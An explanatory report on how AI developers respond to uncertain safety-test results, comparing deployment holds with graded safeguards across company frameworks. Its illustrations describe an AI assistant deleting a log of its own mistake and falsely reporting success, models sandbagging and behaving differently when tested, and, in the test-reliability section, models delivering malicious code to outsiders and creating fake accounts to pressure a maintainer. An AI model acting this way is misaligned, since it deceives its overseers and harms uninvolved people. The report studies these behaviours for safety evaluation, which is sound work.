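# Graded safeguards or a deployment hold: how to respond to unreliable AI safety tests

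## What is the difference between a deployment hold and a graded response?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test each one before releasing it. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and others for bad behaviour, such as deceiving the people the model works for. When a test result is worrying, the company can impose a deployment hold, which means it does not release the model until a stated condition is met. It can instead use a graded response, which means choosing from a set of increasingly severe measures, between unrestricted release and a hold, to match the strength of the evidence.

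Suppose a company has just finished an office assistant model with access to email, files and a code editor. Its testers run the model through 100 invented scenarios, and it does the job in 97. In the other 3 it does something troubling, such as deleting a log file that records its own mistake and then reporting that all went well. The launch is two weeks away, and nobody at the company knows whether the scenarios resemble anything customers will do.

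The small number of cases is the lesser problem. If the 100 scenarios were a random draw from a larger pool, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the rate across that pool between roughly 0.6% and 8.5%, and testing more scenarios would narrow the range. But more testing of the same kind can't show how often real work resembles the scenarios in the pool. If customers start a million sessions a day, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 incidents daily if every session were like the tests, but only 3 if one session in ten thousand were. The company has to choose a response without knowing which number is closer to the truth.

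### The options, and who pays for each

The developer could release the model as it stands. If the behaviour then causes damage, much of it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that many potential harms from AI affect third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to invest in preventing them.

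Monitoring is the mildest restriction. Everybody gets the model, but the company runs software that scans its use for signs of trouble and blocks an answer or closes an account when it finds them. This takes computing and staff time, and customers lose some privacy and have some requests refused. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with filters that divert queries on some topics to a weaker model. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and put the average at under 5% of sessions. The burden is probably small for most people, but it is far greater for a working biologist than the average suggests. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the filters on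 a later version, Fable 5.2, still block most biology research tasks.

Under restricted access, a company offers a model only to certain users and gives up sales to everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic offered it to partner organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

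A staged release begins with a small group of users and widens if nothing goes wrong. The early users and the people around them take on the risk for everyone else, who must wait for access. But Bengio and colleagues note that a developer has more ways to respond to misuse or unexpected harm if it stages the release or provides access through an online service it controls.

The company could also require itself to find out why the model deleted those logs, either before it takes the next step or by a fixed date. This investigation would take researchers' time and might cause some delay. If the model is already on sale, the public bears the risk while the researchers work.

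A deployment hold harms the developer first and most visibly, because delaying a release for extra testing can lose it market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Would-be customers lose the use of the model, and people who would have benefited from their work lose out too. If those customers buy a riskier product from a rival instead, the hold benefits third parties less than it appears to.

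The intermediate safeguards are monitoring, restricted access, staged release and mandatory investigation, and a company can combine them. It can also apply some of them to every model as minimum safeguards, even when a model passes its tests. The company making the decision bears the full burden of a hold immediately, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on people outside the company.

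### What the tests measure

The 3-in-100 result came from a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when it has the choice. A capability evaluation tests what a model is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports one philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Testers observe only performance, so they can't easily tell whether it tried. Success is therefore much stronger evidence of a capability than failure is of its absence. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, may have been given a badly set-up test, or may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

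A test of a model's propensities may have no right answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a test item for risk aversion that offers a model $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. A competent model can pick any of the three, and its choice is evidence of a leaning. In the paper's experiments, systems with similar abilities but different leanings performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities.

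The distinction affects which safeguard makes sense. Vetting users helps when the worry is a capability, such as writing attack code, because the danger comes largely from malicious users. If the worry is that the model deletes logs of its own accord, that can happen while it works for an honest customer, so vetting does little except reduce the number of customers. Monitoring then has to cover the model's actions as well as the user's requests.

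Either kind of evaluation can have poor reliability or poor validity. Test reliability is the degree to which repeated tests of the same model give the same result. Language models produce their answers partly at random, so a second run of the 100 scenarios might yield 1 troubling case, or 6. The people or programs that score the transcripts may also disagree about what counts as troubling. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats the consistency of scoring, or inter-rater reliability, as a separate problem. Test validity is the degree to which a result reflects the property that matters, in this case danger in real use. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to ask whether a questionnaire measured an abstract property such as a personality trait, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts.

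A test can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that were given extra training to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as their more dependable counterparts on benchmarks, the field's standardised tests. A developer could have rerun those benchmarks many times and got the same score without discovering the problem.

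*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contains a rubric for scoring evaluations of roughly this sort, which can be used to judge whether the 3 in 100 result is valid. To score well on validity, a study must define precisely what it measures and distinguish it from similar behaviours, for instance strategic deception from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It must also address more ordinary explanations, such as the model having followed an instruction. Perhaps the prompt in those three scenarios included an instruction to leave the folder tidy. The rubric has a middle mark for findings that are suggestive but shouldn't be taken at face value, and the three deleted logs probably belong there until someone has read the transcripts.

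Unlike a bridge or a drug, a model can recognise that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness can change its behaviour. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is under evaluation. Without that invariance, the company cannot tell whether the model will behave better or worse in real use than it did in the test. The three bad scenarios might be the only ones the model failed to recognise as tests, in which case it will behave worse in real use. Or the model might have deleted the logs because it thought it was in an exercise with no consequences, in which case it will behave better.

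### Misses and false alarms

Somebody has to set a limit before a rate of 3 in 100 can count as a pass or a fail. The office assistant is flagged if the limit is 1 in 100 and passes if it is 5 in 100. A finding above the limit is called the trigger because it sets off a response under a rule.

A miss is a dangerous model that passes the test, and a false alarm is a safe model that the test flags. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, so a test that flags 12 out of 20 dangerous models has a sensitivity of 60%. Lowering the score at which the test flags a model catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. Changing that score can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

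Developers also write about "false positives" in their filters, where the mistake affects a single request instead of a whole model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 applies the term to uses that a filter is not intended to block, and says the filters will continue to block some benign requests to maintain a wider safety margin. So a company that responds to a doubtful test with filters avoids the risk of holding back a whole model by mistake, but it will regularly block some harmless requests.

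### Three separate distinctions

People who favour holds tend to picture a firm rule that permanently stops a model, while people who favour graded responses tend to picture flexible managers making adjustments. Each picture combines features that don't have to occur together.

A response is graded if it allows any options between release and no release, and all-or-nothing if it allows none. Mythos Preview was under restricted access, since outside organisations were using it. This is easy to mistake for a deployment hold because the public could not use the model.

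A response is binding if a rule requires it and discretionary otherwise. Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities or behaviour to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, quotes a binding hold from the framework of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which rules out deploying models with capabilities that it rates High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". A graded response can be just as binding. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that commits to adding tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model is found to be capable of helping novices make weapons of mass harm. The restriction on Mythos Preview, by contrast, was discretionary, as Anthropic says in a footnote that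 the decision did not stem from the requirements of its framework. Even the binding rules are weaker than the term suggests, because companies write them and can change them, though California's Senate Bill 53 does require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

A response is reversible if the company can undo it later. The "until" in OpenAI's rule makes that hold temporary by design. Some holds are very short. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review the behaviour of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it widely, and released it internally once the review had gone well. Graded measures can be temporary too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" in the filters while the company works to reduce false positives. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, is plainly irreversible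 because the company cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Even a reversible response can have lasting effects, since a developer that lifts a hold does not get back the months or the customers it lost.

The office-assistant company could therefore adopt a binding, reversible graded response, such as a rule that any result above 2 in 100 triggers monitoring and a 30-day investigation, with no exceptions. Its chief executive could instead impose a discretionary, temporary hold by delaying deployment for a week because the deleted logs looked bad.

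A fair comparison of the two structures should make them equally binding and equally reversible. They can then be compared by expected loss, the average loss from a response with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the flagged model is dangerous, intermediate safeguards stop only part of the harm, and leakage is the share that still occurs. A hold stops all the harm from release while it lasts, but if the flagged model is safe, it also forfeits all the benefit of release for that time. If a dangerous model passes the test, neither structure triggers a response, and the public has only whatever minimum safeguards the company applies to every model. The question is which structure's expected loss grows more slowly as the test deteriorates and misses more dangerous models or flags more safe ones, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing.

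## How do developers' safety frameworks combine tiers with holds?

Most developers that have published a frontier safety framework combine a graded response with a deployment hold. They set capability thresholds, require stricter safeguards at each higher threshold, and promise not to release a model that has crossed a threshold until the required safeguards are working. Customers then get the model with extra restrictions.

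If tests suggest that a model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon, a developer that has already built filters for dangerous chemistry can switch them on and launch on schedule. Otherwise, it must hold the model until its engineers build them, which might take three weeks or a year. The length of the hold depends on how well the developer prepared, and hardly at all on how alarming the result was.

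Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's policy deserves the closest look because it began with an apparently firm promise to stop, and the company has since replaced most of that promise.

### Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2025

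Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began with numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that the right safeguards had been hard to specify for models several generations away. If a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development as well as deployment, which went further than a deployment hold. Pausing development makes sense for the worst dangers, since a thief can steal a model that the company has never released.

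The first policy also had a margin for error. Anthropic was to repeat its tests whenever a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold. It was to set the trigger so that a model reaching it would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model would therefore reach the trigger at least one round of testing before it became dangerous. In practice, the company couldn't tell how wide the margin was. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently make such predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates.

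Version 2.0, of October 2024, dropped the number and made three changes that matter more here.

The first concerned autonomy. The 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards if a model could replicate and adapt on its own, which roughly means copying itself and continuing to run without human help. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically trigger a higher standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because it had decided that abilities at that level didn't call for ASL-3. It had picked the original threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were.

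The checkpoint is a binding rule that requires only an investigation. This means a false alarm does little harm, but the alarm doesn't stop anything by itself even when it's correct. If the follow-up tests have the same flaws as the first ones, a dangerous model can trigger the investigation and still be released without stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also changed how it judged whether a model was below a threshold. It had previously specified the tests in advance, but from October 2024 its staff had to make an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so doubt favoured stricter safeguards. For example, a model that scores just under a fixed limit on a biology test would have passed before. Under the newer rule, staff may well fail to show that such a model is a safe distance from danger, in which case the stricter safeguards apply.

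By February 2026 this rule had become awkward to apply. One threshold was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and Anthropic reported that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. This was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed it.

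The remaining change let the safeguards vary with who would use the model. For general access, a model covered by ASL-3 still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack its defences. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, access controls and monitoring together were enough. Anthropic planned to vet outside partners on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their planned work. A finding that kept a model from the public could therefore lead to restricted access instead of a hold.

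In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a major rewrite, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the policy also included steps between continuing and stopping. If a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject or sending those questions to a weaker model. If interim measures were not enough, it was to replace the model with a less capable one.

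The 2023 policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0 widened this exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, although many readers took the pause to be binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

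### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. It said that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected.

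Williams and Freund report a further justification, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. The people who interpret a doubtful test usually work for the company that would bear the cost of a hold. A harsher automatic consequence gives them more reason to read the result as a pass, so the test may miss more in practice than its known error rates imply.

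The new policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do. A second list contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Several former commitments moved to the second list, including protection of model weights at roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to resist state-level thieves. Existing ASL-3 protections stayed in place.

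Anthropic now relies on two documents for much of what the pause used to do. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must set out what the company's models can do, how they behave, which safeguards are in place and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that reasoning is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve the report.

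A company can satisfy a reporting rule and still release the model. Anthropic even promises to say openly when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Williams and Freund observe that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the modest commitments on its own list. Holden Karnofsky, the lead author of the rewritten policy, expected some people to be upset. His personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, however binding it looked.

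Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt mainly with outside review and with the definition of the biological weapons threshold. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version on the company's policy page in mid-November.

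Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a model that crosses either must have safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3: filters on what users ask and what the model answers, controls on who may bypass them, continual attempts to break them, and security for the model's weights. These two thresholds still work as the older tiers did. A third covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

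The fourth is automated research, which Anthropic has struggled to define. It is met if AI can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and this plausibly owes a lot to automation. Version 3.0 described the second test as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 clarified that it would not count if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much.

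### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining duties to delay are in Appendix A of version 3.4. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold. A model that is dangerous only because it can help make weapons doesn't trigger them.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

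If competitors do have such models, or soon will, Anthropic must delay only when it has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument for their own systems, and only until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

That leaves out the case where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, though it said it was preparing for exactly that situation when it rewrote the policy. Both duties also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic concedes it often won't have. Under version 2.2, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure how dangerous a model was, but Appendix A requires no delay when the company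 is unsure about the competition.

Anthropic said in a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had determined the automated research threshold was met. It based this on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. METR, an outside reviewer, had considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

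Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and assess its models' alignment systematically. It must also get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try, and submit its reports on all this to external review. These commitments do not include a hold. A delay would follow only if one of the situations in Appendix A applied, and according to Zinner the company was still "evaluating the implications".

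Less than three weeks later, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a delay in training. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He presents the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps towards legislation he would like to see, and hopes to formalise them over time. Anthropic paused by choice, having removed its pause commitment in February. A formal rule may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a separate policy on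 the speed of development.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's 2023 draft framework rated risk on a scale. The risk that remained after safeguards had to be medium or lower before the company released a model, and high or lower before it continued development, according to the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. The April 2025 version has two capability thresholds instead. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented routes to it.

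Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, High capability triggers the hold quoted earlier, which lasts until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Critical capability also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The second requirement is hard to apply because OpenAI can only test a model that it has at least partly trained. By the time a test shows Critical capability, some of the development that the safeguards were supposed to cover has already happened, so the company has to prepare using forecasts or earlier models.

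*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that High capability triggers different measures in different fields. In biology and chemistry, it triggers security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it triggers both, and probably also safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. In AI self-improvement, it triggers only security controls. The commentary adds that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

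Applying this rule is mostly a matter of judging what "sufficiently" means. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approving the release, testing further or adding protection. The company's leadership then decides. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. The rule is firmer than Anthropic's current one because it clearly makes no release the default, but OpenAI itself decides when it has met the condition.

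An unclear result leads to provisional safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not classified the model but strengthened its security controls while testing continued. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI therefore strengthened its controls on the basis of a finding that was milder than a full classification and much quicker to reach.

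OpenAI is now rewriting the framework that contains these rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company said on 18 August that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. The article's title refers to a breach of the AI-hosting company Hugging Face by another unreleased OpenAI model. The same day, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the two developments had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

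OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote the least about their highest tiers, and both revisited their policies as their models approached those tiers. Safeguards for the highest tiers are the hardest to build, so a hold there would last the longest. A developer gives up very little by promising a hold at a distant threshold, so the promise is weak evidence of what it will do when it reaches that threshold.

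### Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separates the warning from the danger more explicitly than the other two developers. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. How strictly the framework recommends protecting a model's weights depends on the level. It recommends stricter protection for a model that could automate AI research than for one that could significantly help with a cyberattack.

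The company runs early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold set low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Anthropic's abandoned buffer used the same idea, but with a fixed multiple. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, but the alert alone doesn't stop a release.

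If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google cannot release the model generally until a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. For the most advanced AI research capabilities, the 2025 version of the framework extends this review to large-scale internal use.

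The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, also covered models that trigger the alert before the safeguards are ready. The company would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps, such as running a more precise test. The second option makes sense if the alert was a false alarm, since a more precise test may well end an unnecessary hold. But it also gives a company impatient to launch a reason to keep testing until it gets a more favorable result.

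Amazon's framework of February 2025 has fewer stages than Google DeepMind's and is closer to a simple deployment hold. It sets critical capability thresholds for weapons of mass harm, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. If a model meets one and Amazon's existing safeguards can't adequately reduce the risk, the company will not deploy it until it has found and added safeguards that do. The main judgment is whether the safeguards are adequate.

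The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes models, has the most graded of these systems. It gives each model a risk score from one to five based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Engineers document their test results for models at the low end, while the company calls for a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval for those at the high end. Whether a high-scoring model is held back therefore depends largely on that leader's decision.

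The table compares the three most detailed frameworks. It includes Anthropic's superseded version 2.2 because the contrast with version 3.4 is larger than most of the differences between companies.

| Framework | Trigger | Automatic consequence | Room for judgment | When the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | A model reaches a capability threshold | No release without the safeguards for that threshold | Interim measures; lower safeguards if a rival has no equivalent ones | Stricter safeguards, unless staff can show that the model is far enough from the threshold |
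| Anthropic 3.4, weapons | A model could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3 | Anthropic may change individual measures if the overall protection stays as strong | In past cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution |
| Anthropic 3.4, automated research | AI could replace the research staff, or the pace of progress doubles or is expected to | Security research, logging, alignment assessments and reviewed reports; delay only under Appendix A | Whether the threshold is met, and what competitors are doing | No required delay without clear or strong evidence about competitors |
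| OpenAI, High | A model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | What counts as sufficient; adjustment if a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Advisers can ask for further tests or more protection |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well as before release | As for High | With Astra, tighter controls before the final classification |
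| Google DeepMind (2025) | A model reaches an alert threshold, then a critical capability level | A response plan at the alert; for misuse, an approved safety case before general release | How close the model is to the level; whether the safety case is adequate | The alert leads to closer assessment |

When a test result is unclear, most of these companies already use a graded response. They tighten security, test again or temporarily apply the next tier's safeguards. They hold deployment only when a model has crossed a threshold and lacks the safeguards required at that level.

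### Misaligned behaviour triggers less

Nearly all the thresholds in the table are about capabilities. Findings about what a model tends to do have much weaker consequences, as the case of the office assistant that deleted its logs in 3 of 100 tests shows.

Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. To cross it, a system must be heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. The threshold does not depend on whether the model has misbehaved, so a model that misbehaves in every test may still fall short of it. When a system does cross, Anthropic plans to describe the system's capabilities and propensities, and the company's monitoring, in the Risk Reports. The office assistant's deleted logs would appear there as evidence, but they would not require a particular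 safeguard or stop the launch.

The recommendations for the industry go further. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but won't guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

OpenAI sets no threshold for several of the relevant behaviours. Sandbagging, autonomous replication and the bypassing of safety mechanisms are "research categories", which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as areas where understanding is limited or the tests are inadequate. OpenAI studies these behaviours and develops ways to measure them. Misalignment safeguards can become mandatory, but the trigger is High cybersecurity capability combined with large-scale internal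 use, not a finding that the model has deceived anyone.

Google DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. It looks for the point at which a model can reason about its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. This is again a capability threshold, although the danger depends on the model's propensity to do so. The first safeguard DeepMind proposes is automated monitoring of the model's reasoning.

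There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A model that can't do much damage isn't very dangerous even if it behaves badly, and Anthropic says that an early argument against sabotage may rely heavily on a model's limitations. A company can also at least describe what it would mean for a model to help an amateur make a weapon, while nobody has established what rate of log deletion should count as dangerous. But the argument from limitations weakens as models become more capable. Once a model has the skill to do serious damage, reassurance has to come from safeguards and from evidence about how the model behaves, and none of these three frameworks sets a fixed consequence for bad results on behavior. If the office-assistant company adopted one of them unchanged, its managers would still have to decide what to do about 3 in 100.

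## How far can the tests that trigger these responses be trusted?

The right response to the office-assistant company's result of 3 in 100 depends partly on how that figure could be wrong. Random noise can make it too high or too low, and more testing reduces the error. Bias shifts the figure in one direction, usually making the model look safer, and rerunning the same test repeats the error. A result can also be accurate but ambiguous, when nobody can tell which side of the threshold it falls on.

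A hold of a week or two for more testing may resolve an unclear result if the main problem is noise. When the test is biased, more testing creates false confidence, so safeguards that apply even after a pass matter more. Results can also stay ambiguous for longer than any hold a company would willingly accept, which makes the safeguards it uses in the meantime very important.

### Random noise

The company found 3 bad results in 100, which is compatible with true rates from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 0.6%, only about 1 in 40 batches of 100 would contain 3 or more bad results, and if it were 8.5%, about the same share would contain 3 or fewer.

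If the company flagged any model with more than 2 bad results in 100 scenarios, it would flag a model with a true rate of 1% about 8% of the time and pass a model with a true rate of 5% about 12% of the time. With 1,000 scenarios and the same 2% limit, each mistake would happen well under 1% of the time. Thirty bad results in 1,000 would narrow the interval to between 2.0% and 4.3%.

A model that does nothing wrong in 100 scenarios could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, the rate that originally worried the company. This estimate assumes that the scenarios are independent. Running 20 scenarios five times each also gives 100 results, but if an odd detail in one scenario causes the model to fail, it will probably do so in all five repeats, so the real uncertainty is larger.

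Real tests are often this small. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and in some runs the models attacked real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

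AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a rate of 21% with an interval from about 10% to 36%. AISI was evaluating capabilities, so it learned about the model's propensities by accident.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI without an internet connection. They restarted it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work, which a model on a long task uses in place of the full record. They made up to 16 edits, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then carried on, with a simulator generating realistic responses to its actions. Mythos 5 continued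 the attack in all 25 runs with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 31%).

The wording of a test can matter as much as its size. The researchers also stopped the models and asked them about the attack directly, using several wordings. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. A tester who asked only the second question, however many times, would have found little wrong with the other three of those six.

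### Bias in the set-up

Weak elicitation is the most common source of bias. Testers don't give the model the time, tools or circumstances in which the behaviour would appear, so they underestimate it. The second half of AISI's investigation, which went beyond the original incident, shows this effect.

An automated system wrote 100 scenarios, each with a hacking challenge, a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the environment. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each of eight Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

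| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the model's reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
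| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 4.8's 8% rate is probably too low. In 153 of its 200 runs, the model ran out of room for more text before the test was due to end, and Järviniemi and colleagues think longer tests could have produced a higher rate.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same attack rate for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical difficulties, so GPT-5.5 might well attack more often where attacking is easier. A rule based only on the attack rate would treat the two models alike.

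Mythos 5's rate was nearly three times as high here as in the original exercise, although the model was the same. Part of the gap comes from differences in what AISI counted and how it set up the tasks. Neither figure is a fixed property of the model, so a company can't assume that either would hold in its customers' offices.

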